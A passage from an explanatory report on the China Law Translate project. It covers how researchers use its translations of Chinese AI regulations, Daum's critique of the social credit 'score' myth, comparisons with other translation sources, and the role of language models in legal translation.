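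Article 30 of the same measures brings back the fines that the CAC had dropped from its 2023 rules on generative AI. Where other laws set no penalty, a provider may have to pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if a violation harms people's lives or health.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment uses the translations mainly to let readers look up the rules he discusses. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) links to the project's pages for the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on deep synthesis. Sheehan lists each rule's main duties and traces them back through Chinese policy debates. He found, for example, that technology companies had steered regulators away from the ominous word "deepfakes" and towards "deep synthesis". A translator who chose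 the more familiar English word would have hidden this lobbying. Sheehan also thanks Daum for "feedback and corrections" on a draft.

AGORA's use of the project's text is a sign of confidence, because the archive belongs to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which publishes its own translations. The entry has other weaknesses, though. It dates the proposal to 10 July 2024, a year after enactment, and an editor has not yet reviewed its machine-generated summary. It reproduces only the English and carries a warning that translators' notes may be missing.

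The Australian National University also archived the translation, from a copy it accessed on 28 July 2023. Unlike the project's editable page, archived copies give researchers a fixed text to cite, and they would survive if the site closed. But they also keep any mistakes that the project later corrects on its page.

There is less evidence of use by journalists and politicians, and it is older. China Law & Policy reported in 2015 that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the US Congress had cited the site, but did not name the articles or documents. Some readers at the time came for court documents, such as the verdict against the activist Xu Zhiyong, or for Daum's explanation of "picking quarrels", a poorly understood offence that the authorities had used to detain activists.

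### The social credit "score"

Daum's best-known use of the documents was to dispute the claim that China gives every citizen a score. He specializes in criminal procedure and wanted to know whether officials were using the social credit system to punish people without going through the courts. He told The China Project in 2022 that he quickly found they were not, and that almost everything he was reading about the system was wrong.

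By 2018 such accounts had reached the White House. The China Project's *Social credit system* (2018) quotes Vice President Mike Pence calling social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Daum responded on his podcast for the site and in a long interview, China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), where he gave a Wired article about a three-digit score as an example of the mistake.

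Daum had already translated many of the directives and local regulations, and had condensed the government's plan for 2014 to 2020 into an 11-page list of actions. In these documents he found three main things: credit reports for lenders, blacklists of people and companies that had broken particular rules, and a campaign to promote honesty. Part of the confusion came from translation. The word for the lending part is 征信 (*zhengxin*), which Daum translates as "credit reporting" rather than "credit scoring" because the central bank's reports list a person's debts and assets without a score.

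The blacklists had serious consequences. The aviation authority had always been able to ban passengers for fighting at a boarding gate, but agreements between agencies also let it ban people for securities violations. Daum argued that officials had to base each listing on a specific violation, not on a rating of the person's whole life. He found scores in a few local trials but said the worst a bad score could bring was shame. Shanghai had a voluntary app that scored its users, but the city's social credit regulation mentioned neither the app nor a score.

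He kept making this case as new documents came out. In *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Daum (2021) used two drafts from the State Council's General Office to argue that social credit was mostly a bureaucratic link between existing legal systems. On Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, he wrote that no higher-level document mentioned a score, and that the few dozen regions with scoring systems had only nominal rewards and punishments.

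Other researchers give the local systems more weight. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford University research brief, distinguishes four types of social credit system, one of which consists of city programmes that collect data on behaviour and combine rewards with punishments. The brief supports Daum's view that there is no single national system. The documents he translated are strong evidence against a national score but weaker evidence of how a city treats residents with low scores, because local officials may do more or less than the regulations provide for.

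By 2022 Daum had given up hope of dispelling the social credit myth. Accurate translations had been freely available all along, but they only helped people who read them. People in China joked online about losing social credit points, although they knew the system did not work that way. Daum had also heard that the people planning the EU's AI rules were certain they wanted to ban autonomous weapons and citizen scores like China's. The EU's AI Act now prohibits some forms of social scoring. Daum saw some value in this, since even a mistaken picture of China had made Europeans consider what they did not want algorithms to do. He thought the myth lasted because people already feared a digital ranking of citizens and took "social credit" as the name for it.

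### DigiChina, CSET and paid services

Chinese AI rules are often available in several English translations. DigiChina, a project at Stanford, published Huang and colleagues' translation of the April 2023 draft on generative AI. It is free and lists its translators and editor, so readers know who is responsible for the wording. China Law Translate's page on the Interim Measures names no individual. DigiChina concentrates on digital policy, while China Law Translate also covers subjects such as criminal procedure and family law.

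CSET's translations are free too. It hires a translator, names an editor and archives the Chinese source, so readers can still check the translation if a Chinese agency moves or deletes the page. But CSET can be slow. Its English version of an August 2025 draft on AI ethics is dated May 2026, about nine months later. That delay hardly matters to a historian, but it is too long for someone who wants to comment on a draft. China Law Translate's page on the Interim Measures has the same date as the rule's release.

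The subscription service China Law & Practice falls between the two on speed. *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interaction Services Using Artificial Intelligence* (Mok, 2026), its translation of the draft on human-like AI, is dated 16 January 2026, 20 days after the CAC released the draft and nine days before comments closed. A company's lawyers may well find access to more than 3,000 documents worth paying for. The service suits policy researchers less well, because most of their readers could not open the translation to check a quotation.

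Translated titles also vary. Mok writes "Anthropomorphic Interaction Services", while Perez, who cites the project's page, writes "Human-like Interactive" services. The safest way to find every version of a rule is therefore to search for its Chinese title. Having two versions is useful because readers can ask a Chinese speaker about the sentences that differ.

### Gaps in coverage and outdated drafts

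An English text doesn't gain legal force from careful editing or a named translator. The English version of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) opens with a note that the Chinese text prevails if the two differ. South Korea's government publishes official English versions of its AI laws, and Perez distinguishes these from the translations of Chinese laws, which he marks as unofficial.

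The project covers only what Daum and a small number of volunteers choose to translate, and some important documents have had no English version from anyone. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) listed the main Chinese documents on AI governance with links to translations. He noted, 16 months after its release, that a March 2022 policy on the ethics of science and technology had no English translation. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the policy, which named AI as one of three areas of particular concern.

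Technical standards may be another gap. They often contain practical details that a rule leaves out. For example, one standard in Perez's survey, on basic safety requirements, provides for suspending a user's service after three violations in a row or five in a day. The Interim Measures give no such numbers. CSET translates technical standards, but it is unclear whether China Law Translate does.

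Reliance on Daum is a weakness. No plan is publicly known for who would run the site if he stopped, and he has unusual influence over how English speakers understand a Chinese AI rule. In 2023 he translated the draft measures, wrote the overview and explained them on a podcast, and he later corrected Sheehan's paper on the earlier rules. His expertise probably improved all of these, but a reader who finds the same interpretation in several places may be getting only one person's view. Daum has tried to involve more people since the beginning, and in 2022 he again invited listeners to take part.

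Drafts create a different problem, because an accurate translation of a draft can be out of date once the final rules are published. Sheehan's 2023 paper came out on 10 July, three days before the CAC published the final Interim Measures. It described the draft's strict demands on training data and made clear that they came from a draft, but the CAC had already softened them. Carnegie later added a note to the web page saying that the final regulation was "significantly less restrictive". The PDF does not have the note in the same places, so someone who downloads it could easily repeat requirements that never took effect.

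The project's comparison chart guards against this only for people who follow the link to it, as Longterm Wiki's mistaken summary showed.

### Rules on paper and in practice

Sheehan disagrees with foreign analysts who see little point in studying rules that the Communist Party can ignore. He argues that the rules will change how Chinese companies build AI products, including those they export. Daum answered the same objection on the 2022 podcast by saying that if Chinese law is just whatever the Party wants, then "let's research the laws and see what the Party wants."

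These are good reasons to read the rules, but neither shows that officials apply them as written. Sheehan describes parts of the process that no translation could reveal. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss the filings, they reportedly showed little understanding of the technical details, and company representatives resorted to metaphors and simplified language. A reader can learn from the rule that a company must file, but not how closely anyone will examine the filing.

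Daum made a similar concession in the 2018 interview with China Law & Policy. He explained that people on a blacklist could challenge the underlying penalty through the agency or in court, but said that listeners might find these methods unreliable, "China's system being what it is". The same caution applies to the power in Article 21 to suspend an AI service. The translation shows that regulators have this power, but finding out how often they use it requires penalty notices, court decisions or interviews with companies.

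### Whether language models make the site redundant

Daum said in April 2023 that he had not used ChatGPT to translate the draft measures. Since then, language models have made it easy for anyone to get a readable English version of a Chinese rule within minutes. That weakens one of his original reasons for the site, that translation took more time than any one person had.

Machine translations of the Interim Measures already circulate and can be hard to recognise. The law firm Sidley hosts an English copy of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which someone printed from the regulator's website in April 2024. It has "make" on one line and "No. 15" below, where a lawyer would expect "Order No. 15". The Chinese word 令 (*ling*) can mean an order or, as a verb, to make something happen, and a browser's translation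 tool probably picked the wrong sense.

The same slip also appears in the copy of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on the internet policy site Digital Watch. The site calls the text an "unofficial translation", the label AGORA also gives the project's version. Readers can tell from this label that the text has no legal force, but not whether anyone who knows Chinese law has read it.

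The mistake is also a poor guide to what machines can do now. In *A Comparative Study on the Quality of English-Chinese Translation of Legal Texts*, Ding compared ChatGPT with four online translation systems and found that all of them translated legal texts from Chinese into English satisfactorily. Today's models are much stronger than early versions of ChatGPT. In *TransLaw*, Xuan, Sin and colleagues (2025) had several language-model agents collaborate on legal translation for Hong Kong. This resembles Daum's idea of many people improving one text, but it doesn't require volunteers. However, Hong Kong kept its English common law system after 1997, so success there might not carry over to rules from mainland ministries.

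The project's translation also contains a mistake, with "models" where Article 19 says "scale". A current language model could probably find it if given the Chinese and English together. Checking translations may be the most useful thing a model can do for the site's readers, because those who don't know Chinese previously had no practical way to check a sentence. The site makes this easier by putting the two texts side by side.

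Checking one model against another can miss errors that both make. Perez had two models from different companies independently classify 1,400 reports of AI incidents. When he reviewed 24 cases on which they agreed, he rejected their classification in five. He was testing classification, not translation, but two models could also misread a legal term in the same way.

He was therefore comfortable using language models for a large reading task, but he quoted China's rules from the project's pages. A published translation gives researchers a common text to cite and argue about. If each researcher generated a new one, two papers could quote different English for the same article, and readers would have trouble telling whether the difference came from a disagreement about the law or just from different software. Besides translating, someone also has to notice that a new rule matters, find the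 final version and explain what changed, as Daum did for the Interim Measures.

A good language model is now the obvious place to start with an untranslated document. It could also ease the shortage of translators that has held the project back from the beginning. It is not publicly known whether Daum or his volunteers have used one since 2023. If they do, a note on the page would alert readers to watch for fluent but wrong sentences, which are the hardest errors to spot from the English alone.
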